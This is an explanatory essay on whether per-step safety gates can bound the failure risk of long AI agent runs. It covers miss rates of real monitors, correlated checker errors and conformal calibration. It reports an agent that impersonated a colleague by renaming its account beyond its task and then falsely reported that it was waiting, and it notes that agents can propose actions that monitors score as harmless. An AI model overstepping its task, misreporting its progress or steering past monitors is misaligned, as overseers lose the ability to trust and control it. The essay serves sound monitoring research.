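# Whether Checking Each Step Can Bound the Failure of Long Agent Runs

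## Agents, runs and step checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking one action after another. The model reads the task, picks an action such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message, receives the result and picks again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text the model reads, executes its actions and keeps the records. One task can take hundreds of actions, and developers commonly add a safeguard that checks each action just before or just after it takes effect. Developers can measure the error rate of such a check, but the people who rely on it want to know how likely the whole task is to end badly.

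A *run*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T. The number of steps, T, is the *horizon*. A *state* is everything about the situation at one step that affects what happens next. For an agent, that includes the files, the mailbox and the bank balance, as well as the agent's own history, since a language model picks its next action based on the text so far. Including the history makes the next state depend only on the present state and action, which the mathematics requires. But it also means that an agent hardly ever meets the same state twice, so nobody can measure an error rate for each state, and published rates are averages over some collection of states. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. In practice, an agent's policy is the model and its harness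 together.

The length of a run, T, depends on what is counted. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list turns, tool calls, tokens, minutes and changes to outside systems as possible measures. They describe a 22-minute run in which the agent took 98 actions but made only two changes to anything outside itself. Repeated failures can also stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long run may be a result of errors as well as an opportunity for them. For step checks, the convenient unit is one proposed action, because that is what each check evaluates.

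### What a step check does

A *step check* is a monitor that gives a verdict or a score at each action. *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such monitors, defines one as a function that labels a proposed action safe or unsafe to execute. The function's inputs are the proposed action, the history of earlier actions and results, the user's request and, where available, the tool descriptions. Many checks use less information. A payment filter, for example, may receive only the payment order, so it cannot catch problems that don't appear in the order.

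When a judge checks a run matters as much as what input it receives. Judges of finished runs can find a harmful action but cannot prevent it, a distinction *StepSafe* (2026) draws in its survey of earlier monitors. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to audit completed runs and to check tool actions before they execute.

Once a step check returns a verdict, the system can log it, warn someone or block the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that real-time controls are more necessary when the stakes are higher and actions are harder to reverse. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deletions and sent messages. Logging a wrong payment creates a record but does not return the money. A step check that can stop or replace an action before it takes effect is a *gate*. In Ray's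 formal model (*What Can Be Enforced?*, 2026), a gate can only allow each action, block it or substitute another.

A gate can make two kinds of error. It can let a violating action through (a *miss*) or stop an acceptable one (a *false block*). The miss rate, β, is the share of violating actions that it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. The denominators differ, so neither rate can be calculated from the other. A stricter threshold usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-block rate. Ray defines both rates relative to a probability distribution over histories and actions, so the same gate can have a different β when the situations change. Blocking itself changes the situations, because the agent then proposes something else and the run takes a different course. Ray shows that scores from runs without a gate do not always determine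 how the agent and the gate will perform together.

### A gate in current use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate called "auto mode". A second model, the classifier, replaces the person who would otherwise approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier that can block an agent's actions. File reads and searches skip the classifier. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because people can review them through version control. Shell commands, web fetches, external tools and file operations elsewhere go to a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before it answers. The classifier receives only the user's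 messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose and the tool results so that neither the agent's justifications nor text planted on a web page can sway the verdict. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system brings in the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

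Anthropic found a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The March article gives two figures for misses, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds two from later versions, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an independent one.

| Violating actions in the test | Size of test | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
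| Real actions beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% | Anthropic, March |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic, March |
| A clearly dangerous command swapped into a coding session | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic, August |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research, after fixes | not given | 7% | Anthropic, August |
| Actions on tasks with deliberately unclear scope | 253, safe and unsafe together | 81% | Ji and colleagues, April |

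Ji and colleagues wrote tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the reach or the risk was not. More than a third of the state-changing actions (36.8%) were edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier never receives. Among the actions it did evaluate, the classifier missed 70.3% of the violating ones and stopped 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to a different workload and see no contradiction. That explanation seems right, but it means that a miss rate for auto mode has to be reported with the workload it was measured on.

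In the test with 1,053 sessions, paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they reviewed, but only about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The classifier's block rate on the same commands stayed flat regardless of session length. However, the experimenters inserted the commands themselves, so the test does not show how the classifier performs in situations that an agent reaches through its own earlier mistakes.

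OpenAI's Codex has a similar gate, a separate agent that reviews requests to act outside a sandbox (a closed-off working area). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer denied 7 of the other 720. It also caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager action. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

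### An office assistant with 500 steps

Suppose a company gives an AI office assistant access to its mailbox and bank account, and asks it to pay the outstanding invoices and answer the suppliers. The job takes 500 steps, such as reading an email, sending a message or making a payment, so T = 500. The company sets two rules: pay only suppliers on an approved list, and pay no supplier more than €10,000 in a day. (Ray works with a similar assistant and daily cap.) *Run-level failure* is the event that the run as a whole breaks a rule, causes harm or misses its goal.

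A single forbidden payment makes a run fail. Suppose that at step 212 the assistant orders a payment of €4,000 to an account that is not on the list of allowed accounts. A gate can block this payment using only the payment order and the list. If it doesn't, an auditor can later identify the step where the gate failed.

Now suppose every payee is on the list, and the assistant pays one supplier €300 forty times in a day because the supplier bills each small delivery separately. Each payment is acceptable by itself, but the total is €12,000. A gate that keeps a running total would stop the thirty-fourth payment, but one that receives only the proposed action has no grounds for stopping any of them, however accurate it is.

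An early misreading does its damage more slowly. At step 9 the assistant opens a message from the bookkeeper saying that the March invoices are paid and the April ones are due, but it records the reverse. It then pays the March suppliers a second time and tells the April suppliers that they have been paid. Every payment goes to an approved supplier, against a genuine invoice and within the daily limit, and opening the message was harmless too. A check at step 400 would find nothing wrong unless it went back to what the bookkeeper wrote at step 9.

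Wang and colleagues describe a 98-action run in which a real agent failed in this way. The agent, working in a simulated company, had to get a repository's location from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A strict gate might have stopped the renaming, which went beyond the agent's task, but the waiting broke no rule at any step.

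Wang and colleagues also traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from fault to visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. However, a language model did the tracing, and most of the runs were far shorter than 500 steps. The two groups that supplied nearly all of the runs had median lengths of 33 and 9 steps. Because every run in the sample had failed, the figures measure when faults enter, not how often runs fail.

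### From a rate per step to a limit for the run

Suppose someone has measured the error rate per step, of either the agent or its check, on some collection of situations. The question is how small an upper bound B we can prove on the probability of run-level failure in a run of T steps, and what conditions the proof requires. A bound of 1 or more is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

A forbidden payment goes out only if the assistant proposes it and the gate then lets it through. If the assistant proposes one forbidden payment every thousand steps, and the gate misses 17% of those it faces, forbidden payments go out at a rate of 17 per 100,000 steps, and that risk adds up over the run. The miss rate, β, is the share of violating actions that the gate lets through, and it doesn't measure how many the agent proposes. A gate with a β of 5% can therefore let more harm through than a gate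 with a β of 20% if its agent proposes violations much more often. Even a gate with a β of zero, which stops every forbidden payment, would not prevent the failure involving the bookkeeper's message.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the relevant quantity at each step is the agent's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. The agent's average success rate over all steps of all runs can be quite different, because it includes steps taken after a run had already gone wrong.

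A proved bound differs from an observed average. Zheng and colleagues report that their step check cut the mean success rate of attacks on two agent benchmarks by 77.3% and reduced usefulness by 2.8 points. Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety pipeline had flagged for review, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 6.3% of those with manual approval. These results are good reasons to prefer having the check, but they describe particular tasks and users, and in Anthropic's case only sessions that already looked suspicious. Neither result bounds the failure probability of the next 500-step run.

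An agent's record can be used to calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, but the limit is looser than people tend to expect. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses the rule of thumb that an agent needs less scrutiny after ten approvals without a failure. If the true failure rate is ε and the trials are independent, the chance of ten clean ones is (1 − ε)¹⁰. This equals 5% when ε is 25.9%, so at 95% confidence, ten clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in four. Auto mode's 17% figure is also uncertain, because it is based on 52 real actions and has a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. Such limits apply only under conditions like those of the trial. The ten approvals took place under review, but the operator wants to know the failure rate without review.

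Imitation learning is the field that has worked longest on how the error rate per step relates to the failure rate of a whole run. In it, a system learns to act from the recorded behaviour of an *expert*, such as a skilled driver or a stronger model. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded step as a separate example of a state and the expert's action in it. The error per step on such examples is easy to measure, and in 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed what it implies for a whole run. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains for robots, the learner trains on states that the expert visited, but its own small errors carry it into states that the expert rarely or never saw, where further errors are more likely. In the worst case, the total number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, T, rather than in proportion to T.

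Some language-model agents are literally imitation learners. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) treats training a web agent on a teacher model's runs as behaviour cloning, with the same possible growth. But the analyses apply however an agent got its policy. They need a reference policy and a *deviation rate*, ε, which is the chance per step that the agent acts differently from that reference on a stated collection of states. The office assistant fits this description, with a careful bookkeeper as the expert. The fit is loose in one respect, since an assistant that pays the same invoices in a different order deviates at many steps but harms nobody. The theory limits how much worse the agent does than its expert, and even a careful bookkeeper sometimes pays the wrong account, so the expert's own failure rate has to be added to that limit.

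## Adding up risk over many steps

A run-level bound is easiest to prove for failures that consist of a single forbidden action, such as a payment to an account that is not on the company's list. This bound needs no expert for comparison. Let Fₜ be the event that at step t the agent proposes a violation and the gate lets it through. The run fails if at least one of F₁, …, F_T occurs. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened earlier in the run, the chance of Fₜ is at most r. Then

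P(run fails) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_T) ≤ Tr.

The first inequality is the *union bound*. Adding the probabilities counts every failed run at least once, and a run with three missed violations three times, so the sum can overestimate the probability of failure but never underestimate it. The bound holds even if the steps are not independent. The sum also equals the average number of missed violations per run, which is often easier to estimate.

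If the steps are independent, there is an exact formula. Write q for the chance that the agent proposes a violation at a given step. A step passes without a missed violation with probability 1 − qβ, and T independent steps all do so with probability (1 − qβ)^T. Therefore

P(run fails) = 1 − (1 − qβ)^T.

Ray proves this product formula for a gate that applies the same test afresh at each step.

Suppose the office assistant proposes a forbidden payment at one step in a hundred, so q = 0.01, and the gate misses one violation in ten, so β = 0.1. Then qβ is 0.001. Over 500 steps, the product formula gives a 39% risk of failure, and the union bound gives 50%. To reduce the risk to 1%, the company would need a gate with β near 0.002, which is one miss in 500 violations. Or it could keep the gate and find an agent that proposes a forbidden payment only once in 5,000 steps. At 1,000 steps, the product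 formula gives 63%, but the union bound reaches 1 and is no longer useful.

The 39% figure does not require the steps to be independent. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that 1 − (1 − r)^T is an upper bound if the risk at each step is at most r, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. The proof multiplies the chances of surviving each step, which are all at least 1 − r. But testing a gate usually gives an average over many runs, which does not show that the risk stays below r after every clean history. Averages alone support only the union bound.

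### Misses that fall in the same runs

If the chance of a missed violation is 0.001 at each of 500 steps, the run-level risk can be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. It is 0.1% if every step's misses fall in the same runs, and 50% if no run contains more than one miss. Independent misses give a risk between these extremes. Even knowing the correlation between every pair of steps does not determine the run-level risk. Li constructs two three-step processes in which each step fails half the time and every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.08. One process fails in 73% of runs and the other in 96%.

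Suppose the office assistant's gate misses every violation in 10% of runs, say those with invoices in a language it handles badly, and catches every violation in the rest. Its average miss rate is still 10%. Nearly every run contains at least one proposed violation, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is 99.3%, so the run-level risk is about 10%, compared with 39% if misses are independent. The average number of missed violations per run is 0.5 in both cases, but here they are concentrated in fewer runs, with about five in each failed run against 1.3 under independence. If damage is proportional to the number of forbidden payments, the company's expected damage is the same in both cases.

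Some evidence suggests that real agents' step outcomes cluster in this way. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, successes at different steps of the same game were positively correlated for both models tested. Multiplying the average success rates therefore underestimated the chance of succeeding at every step, at all lengths beyond a few steps. This supports using the product formula as a cautious estimate, but the evidence comes from one simulated environment and concerns task steps, not a gate's misses.

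Checking twice at a gate helps less when both checks miss the same errors. If their misses are independent, the second check cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1% and the run-level risk from 39% to 4.9%. In the company's blind runs, the second check misses whatever the first one missed.

| How the gate misses violations | Run-level risk, one look | Run-level risk, two looks |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 10% of the time | 39% | 4.9% |
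| All of them in 10% of runs, none elsewhere | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Li illustrates both effects with two events that each have a 5% probability and have a correlation of about 0.3. Compared with independence, the chance that at least one occurs falls from 9.75% to 8.3%, while the chance that both occur rises from 0.25% to 1.7%. Correlation between steps therefore lowers the risk of a run failing, since any wrong step is enough to fail it, but correlation between two checks on the same action raises the risk that both miss an error.

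Language models often make similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen models roughly estimated numerical quantities. The errors in two answers to the same question had a correlation of about 0.91 when both came from the same model and about 0.59 when they came from different models. Asking the same model again therefore mostly repeats its mistake, while asking a different model provides a better check, though still far from an independent one.

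In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. These figures probably overstate the problem for a payment gate, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer. Still, better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

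Ray gives the range of combined error rates for two checks whose correlation nobody has measured. If each check misses 10% of violations and flags 5% of acceptable actions, and the gate blocks any action that either check flags, then together they miss between 0% and 10% of violations and block between 5% and 10% of acceptable actions. In the worst case, adding the second check doubles the false blocks without catching any more violations.

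A hidden common cause is more dangerous when a harm requires several steps to succeed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks in which an agent must pass a series of milestones in order. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of passing each of two milestones, its chance of passing both in two attempts is 0.01%. But if a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed in 1% of runs and every attempt fail in the rest, that chance is 1%, a hundred times as high. Tests of single attempts from a fresh start give the same results in both cases.

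A cap that truly holds after every history is correspondingly more useful for such tasks. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider four milestones, with ten tests at each and no successes. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these forty tests bound the risk of it completing the task within 169 attempts below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results give that bound for only ten attempts. A small number of tests can give such a low bound because several unlikely things must all happen, whereas the office assistant fails if it makes a single forbidden payment.

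### Setting the threshold from examples

So far the miss rate has been a given number. In practice, many checks produce a score, and the company must choose the threshold above which the gate blocks. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing this threshold with a guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for prediction problems in general. It assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed or how good the check is.

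For a gate, the method works as follows. The company collects n labelled violations and records the score that the check gives each one. For any threshold, it counts the number k that score below it, which are the violations that the gate would let through. It then picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the miss rate it is willing to accept. With 99 labelled violations and an α of 5%, the gate may miss four of them, since (4 + 1)/100 is 5%.

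The proof assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the labelled violations and the next real one would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. If the company could see all n + 1 scores, including the future one, it could choose a threshold that misses at most a share α of them. The future violation is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of being missed is at most α. The company cannot see the future score, so the formula counts that violation as a miss in advance. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the one chosen with all the scores, so it catches every violation that one would have caught.

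The method requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the method can fail by almost any amount. The condition holds for one fixed action, but it may not hold for a whole run, because an agent may respond to a blocked action by proposing a worse one.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 10% missed pixels and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the target. Li points out that the average guarantee does not hold for each particular system, which matters to a company that deploys one gate, calibrated once.

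### What a 1% target costs in data

Ray combines conformal risk control with the union bound to get a certificate for the whole run. If δ is the acceptable risk for a run of T steps, the company calibrates the gate to a miss rate of δ/T. Even if the agent proposed a violation at every step, the chance of missing one would be at most δ/T per step, so the chance of missing any during the run would be at most δ. This bound holds however often the agent proposes violations, and whether or not the steps are independent.

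For 500 steps and a 1% target, δ/T is 0.00002, or one miss in 50,000. If the gate misses none of the n labelled violations, (k + 1)/(n + 1) takes its smallest value, 1/(n + 1). The company therefore needs at least 49,999 labelled violations before any threshold qualifies. With fewer, the method only allows the gate to block every action, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the assistant useless. With exactly 49,999, the threshold must be set at the lowest score among them, so the single most innocent-looking violation determines how many acceptable payments the gate blocks.

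Even then, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate across calibrations, so a particular gate can do worse. If no two violations have the same score, about 37% of such calibrations produce a gate whose true miss rate is above one in 50,000. To be 95% confident that the gate it deploys meets that rate, the company would need about 150,000 violations, and the gate would have to catch them all.

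These numbers are far larger than those in the tests that developers have published. The largest test of Claude Code's auto mode described earlier used 1,053 dangerous commands. If a gate had caught all of them, conformal risk control could have certified a miss rate of one in 1,054. At that rate, a 500-step run could still have a failure risk of up to 47%.

Much of the need for labelled violations comes from treating every step as a possible violation. If the company can establish that the assistant proposes violations at no more than 1% of steps on average, a 500-step run contains at most five on average. The gate can then miss up to 0.2% of violations, and showing that it meets this limit takes 499 labelled violations. But the 1% limit has to hold with the gate in place, when the assistant may try again after each block.

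Calibrating on whole runs removes the factor T without a separate estimate of q. Ray's version takes n labelled runs and records the lowest score among each run's violations. A run counts as a miss if that score falls below the threshold, so a run without violations is never a miss. The company then applies the same formula with α equal to δ. A 1% target requires 99 runs if the gate catches every violation in them. With 999 runs, the gate can miss violations in up to nine and still meet the target.

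| What the company calibrates on | Least data for a 1% risk over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Single violations, with no limit on how often they occur | 49,999 violations |
| Single violations, at no more than 1% of steps on average | 499 violations |
| Whole runs | 99 runs |

The saving is smaller than the table suggests, because someone has to judge all 49,500 actions in 99 runs of 500 steps to find every violation. But most of these actions are harmless, and the company can collect them by letting the assistant work. At q = 0.01, the 99 runs contain about 495 violations, roughly the number in the second row. Collecting 49,999 violations this way would take about 10,000 runs.

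Li's experiments also favour auditing whole runs. They used a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. With enough data, a direct audit of whether either stage failed gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound. Combining separate audits of the stages with a measure of their overlap gave a bound only 0.6% tighter on average. But with too little data, the direct audit did worse than the union bound. *DreamGuard* (2026) already uses whole runs to limit the opposite error, false alerts, by setting its thresholds from the highest score in each safe run.

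### Calibration with 23 judges

Ray tried the per-step calibration on 23 language models acting as judges. The data were 97 legitimate user requests and 35 harmful goals, which served as the violations, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Ray measured single items, so T was 1 and the calibration was not tightened for long runs. Each split used half of the data to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

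At a target of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything, and even a perfect judge would have had to, because half of the 35 violations is at most 18, and 1/(18 + 1) is about 5.3%.

At the 10% target there were enough violations to set a threshold, and the quality of the judge began to matter. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed 1% of the violations but stopped 78% of the acceptable requests (interval 66% to 90%). It must have rated at least one violation in a typical half as safer than most acceptable requests. At the 20% target it missed 13.8%, but the upper limit on that estimate was 26.4%, so the data did not confirm that it met the target.

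These results are a poor guide to the false-block rate of a deployed gate, because the judges saw short instructions without the history or tool call that a gate would normally receive. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a model with 7 billion parameters met the 10% target with a false-block rate of 3%, while a model with 3 billion parameters had a rate of 58% to meet the same target. The shortage of data is a more general problem, because even a better judge would need the same minimum number of labelled violations.

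### A million steps without an error

In one case, checking each step has worked over a far longer run. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

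The model, GPT-4.1-mini, got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. On its own it would almost certainly have failed within a few thousand moves. For each move, Meyerson and colleagues therefore drew several answers and accepted the first one to lead every other by k votes. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently, and all wrong answers agree with one another, the wrong move wins with probability

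(1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million, which is too high for a million moves. A lead of three leaves about one in a billion, so by the union bound the risk for the whole puzzle is at most about 0.1%. Each additional vote in the required lead, k, makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so k only needs to grow with the logarithm of T. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

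The same addition of risks looked discouraging for the office assistant, but it works here because repeated votes can make the error rate per step as small as the number of steps requires. Getting the error rate that low depends on features of the puzzle that few office jobs share. Meyerson and colleagues put a correct strategy into every prompt, so the model only had to apply it. Each move has exactly one right answer under that strategy, and software can compare votes by checking whether they match. The position of the disks and the previous move contain everything the next step requires, so each call started with a short new prompt instead of a growing history. The error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

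It also mattered that the measured error rate applied to the situations in the run. Meyerson and colleagues estimated it on positions sampled from the correct solution, and the run stayed on that path because every accepted move was right. No move took effect until the vote was over, so a wrong answer led only to another call to the model.

The assumption that errors are independent held well enough, though not perfectly. In two trials on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. At one error per thousand, each trial had only about ten errors, so this result rules out a large overlap in errors but not a modest one. The full run contained some unusually hard moves, including one that took 18 votes. Very long or badly formatted answers were wrong more often, and discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and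 colleagues warn that in other tasks a single step with an abnormally high error rate could defeat the method.

In a smaller experiment, the system also had to break the problem down for itself. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached a 95% success rate on six-digit ones. This is some evidence that the approach does not need a strategy supplied in advance, but multiplication has a single correct answer, which makes answers easy to compare. If the assistant that misread the bookkeeper's message put each later payment to a vote, the voters would all agree on the wrong answer because they would all read the same mistaken note.

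### Whether the next violation resembles the labelled ones

All the conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability. Ray's per-step certificate requires the labelled violations to be exchangeable with those the agent will propose in use. The whole-run version requires entire runs to be exchangeable, so the mix of tasks, the tools and the agent must stay the same. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) lists exchangeability among the main limitations of the method and of its own extension. If exchangeability fails, more labelled data of the same kind does not help.

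Li tested this with the network system's classifier, which gave each piece of traffic a set of possible labels, calibrated so that the set would usually contain the true one. On traffic like that in the calibration data, the full two-stage system averaged 92.7%, above its 90% target. Li then applied classifiers calibrated on one dataset to traffic from another. In all twelve combinations tested, the sets missed the true label every time, even where the classifier's best guess was right in 78% of cases. The classifier could still identify much of the traffic, but its confidence scores had shifted, so the old threshold was no longer valid.

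The failure was easy to notice because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. A gate may fail without such an obvious sign. If new kinds of violations receive lower scores, the gate lets them through, and in the log they look like any other permitted action. To detect this, the company would have to label a sample of allowed actions from current use.

The need for large numbers of violations makes this problem worse. Real violations are rare, so a company that wants 50,000 will be tempted to write or generate most of them, and these are the least likely to resemble what its agent does by accident. Auto mode's miss rate differed widely between collections of violations, and a threshold calibrated on one collection would not be guaranteed to work for the others.

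An agent that takes the check into account when choosing its actions breaks exchangeability, because the violations it proposes will tend to be ones the check scores as harmless. Exchangeability can also fail when the agent ignores the check, if its mistakes lead it into situations that the labelled examples do not cover.

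## Step error measured in the wrong situations

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the states where a policy or check was measured and the states where it is used. An agent's own mistakes can cause this shift, and imitation learning has a theorem about how much damage this can do.

The theorem gives each action a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) stands for the average total cost of a run in which policy π takes all T actions, and π* is the expert's policy. The deviation rate, ε, refers to the states that the expert visits. For the office assistant, a tester could go through the records of a careful bookkeeper, ask the assistant at every step what it would do next, and count how often the answer differs from what the bookkeeper did. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then

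J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved this bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) sought a training method that would improve on it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, while multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives 0.1.

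### Where the square comes from

Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* gives a proof that needs little more than the union bound. To illustrate, the bookkeeper does the job, and at each step the assistant names the action it would have taken.

1. The assistant has no influence on this run, so every state is one that the expert visits, and ε applies. If the assistant differs from the bookkeeper at step t with probability εₜ, then ε is the average of ε₁, …, ε_T, and their sum is Tε.
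2. By the union bound, the chance D that the two differ anywhere in the run is at most Tε.
3. Now let the assistant do the job itself. Up to its first difference from the bookkeeper, its run is the same as before, so it departs from the bookkeeper's course with the same probability D. A run without any difference costs exactly what the bookkeeper's run costs.
4. After the first difference, ε gives no information about the assistant, because the bookkeeper may never have been in such a state. At worst the run costs 1 at each of its T steps. The average extra cost is therefore at most D × T, and so at most T²ε.

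One factor of T counts the chances to slip, and the other counts the steps that a slip can spoil.

A task with three states, a start, a path and a ditch, shows that nobody can prove a smaller bound from ε alone. At the start, the right action leads to the path and the wrong one to the ditch, and no action leads out of the ditch. The wrong action and every later step in the ditch each add a penalty of 1, and all other steps add none. Suppose a learner chooses wrongly at the start with probability Tε and never errs on the path. Its average deviation rate on the expert's states is exactly ε. The expert never visits the ditch, so this rate doesn't include the learner's behaviour there. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner lands in the ditch in one run out of ten and gets a penalty of 100 each time. The average penalty is therefore 10 per run, which equals the bound.

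In Ross and Bagnell's own example, the learner's total cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. As before, this means that with probability 1 − εT the learner has the same total cost as the expert, and otherwise it has a cost of 1 at every step.

Slips spread evenly over the run do about half as much damage as slips at the start, because a slip at step 50 can spoil only the steps that remain. If the learner has a 0.1% chance of falling into the ditch at each step, it deviates from the expert on an average of 4.9 steps out of 100. A tester who checked this learner only along the expert's path would correctly report a deviation rate of 0.1%, but the rate on the learner's own runs is 4.9%, nearly fifty times as high.

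The office assistant's misreading of the bookkeeper's message is one such slip. The bookkeeper's records contain no case where the notes have March and April swapped, so no test on those records covers what the assistant does next.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, about a program that predicts a sequence one output at a time. In training, the program receives the correct previous output and gets the next one wrong with probability ε. In use, it receives its own previous output instead, and the expected number of mistakes over T outputs is

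T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this comes to 4.7. The formula applies to outputs with two possible values, where a slip makes every later output wrong until another slip makes them right again. These accidental repairs are why the figure is a little below 4.9. They don't help much in the long term, since about half of the outputs in a long enough sequence are wrong, however small ε is.

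### What the bound means for a run that can fail only once

The square belongs to costs that build up step by step. Run-level failure is a single event, with a cost of 1 however early the slip comes, so step 4 of the proof multiplies D by 1 instead of T. The result is

P(run fails) ≤ P(the expert's run fails) + Tε.

This bound grows only in proportion to T, even though the tester measured ε on the expert's states. It is still weak, because for 500 steps and an ε of 0.001 it adds 50 percentage points to the bookkeeper's own failure rate.

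The proof also depends on ε counting every deviation. A company would probably prefer to count only violations, which are rarer and easier to define, but the proof doesn't work with that count. Misreading a message violates no rule, so it wouldn't be counted, but it takes the assistant to states outside the bookkeeper's records, where the violation rate could be anything. A violation rate measured on ordinary runs therefore gives no bound on run-level failure unless the company also knows how often the assistant reaches such states.

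Counting every deviation from the expert includes harmless ones. Syed and Schapire point out that if an expert chooses at random between two equally good actions, a learner that always picks the same one differs from the expert half the time and loses nothing. For experts who vary in this way, they prove a bound of 2√ε T² instead of εT². In a run of 100 steps, this bound is below the maximum possible cost only if ε is less than one in 40,000, compared with one in 100 for a predictable expert. If the expert is also close to the best possible policy, they can replace 2√ε T² with 4εT³ plus the expert's shortfall from that policy. If ε is one in a million, this reduces the 100-step bound from 20 to 4 plus the shortfall.

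### An agent and its gate as one policy

Applying these theorems to a gate takes a short inference, because none of them is about monitors. Suppose a gate replaces each action it blocks with the one the expert would have taken. The agent and the gate together are then a policy, since they give an action for every state. This policy deviates from the expert only where the agent deviates and the gate lets the deviation through. If the assistant differs from the bookkeeper at 1% of steps and the gate misses a tenth of these differences, ε for the pair is 0.001. False blocks take up the expert's time but do no other harm, because the replacement is the expert's own action.

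How much the company can conclude from this 0.001 depends on where it comes from.

| What the company measured | Chance that a 500-step run deviates at all | Average number of deviating steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations at 0.1% of steps, on the bookkeeper's runs | up to 50% | up to 250 |
| Deviations at 0.1% of steps, on the gated assistant's own runs | up to 50% | 0.5 |
| Any deviation in 1% of runs, on the bookkeeper's runs | 1% | up to 5 |

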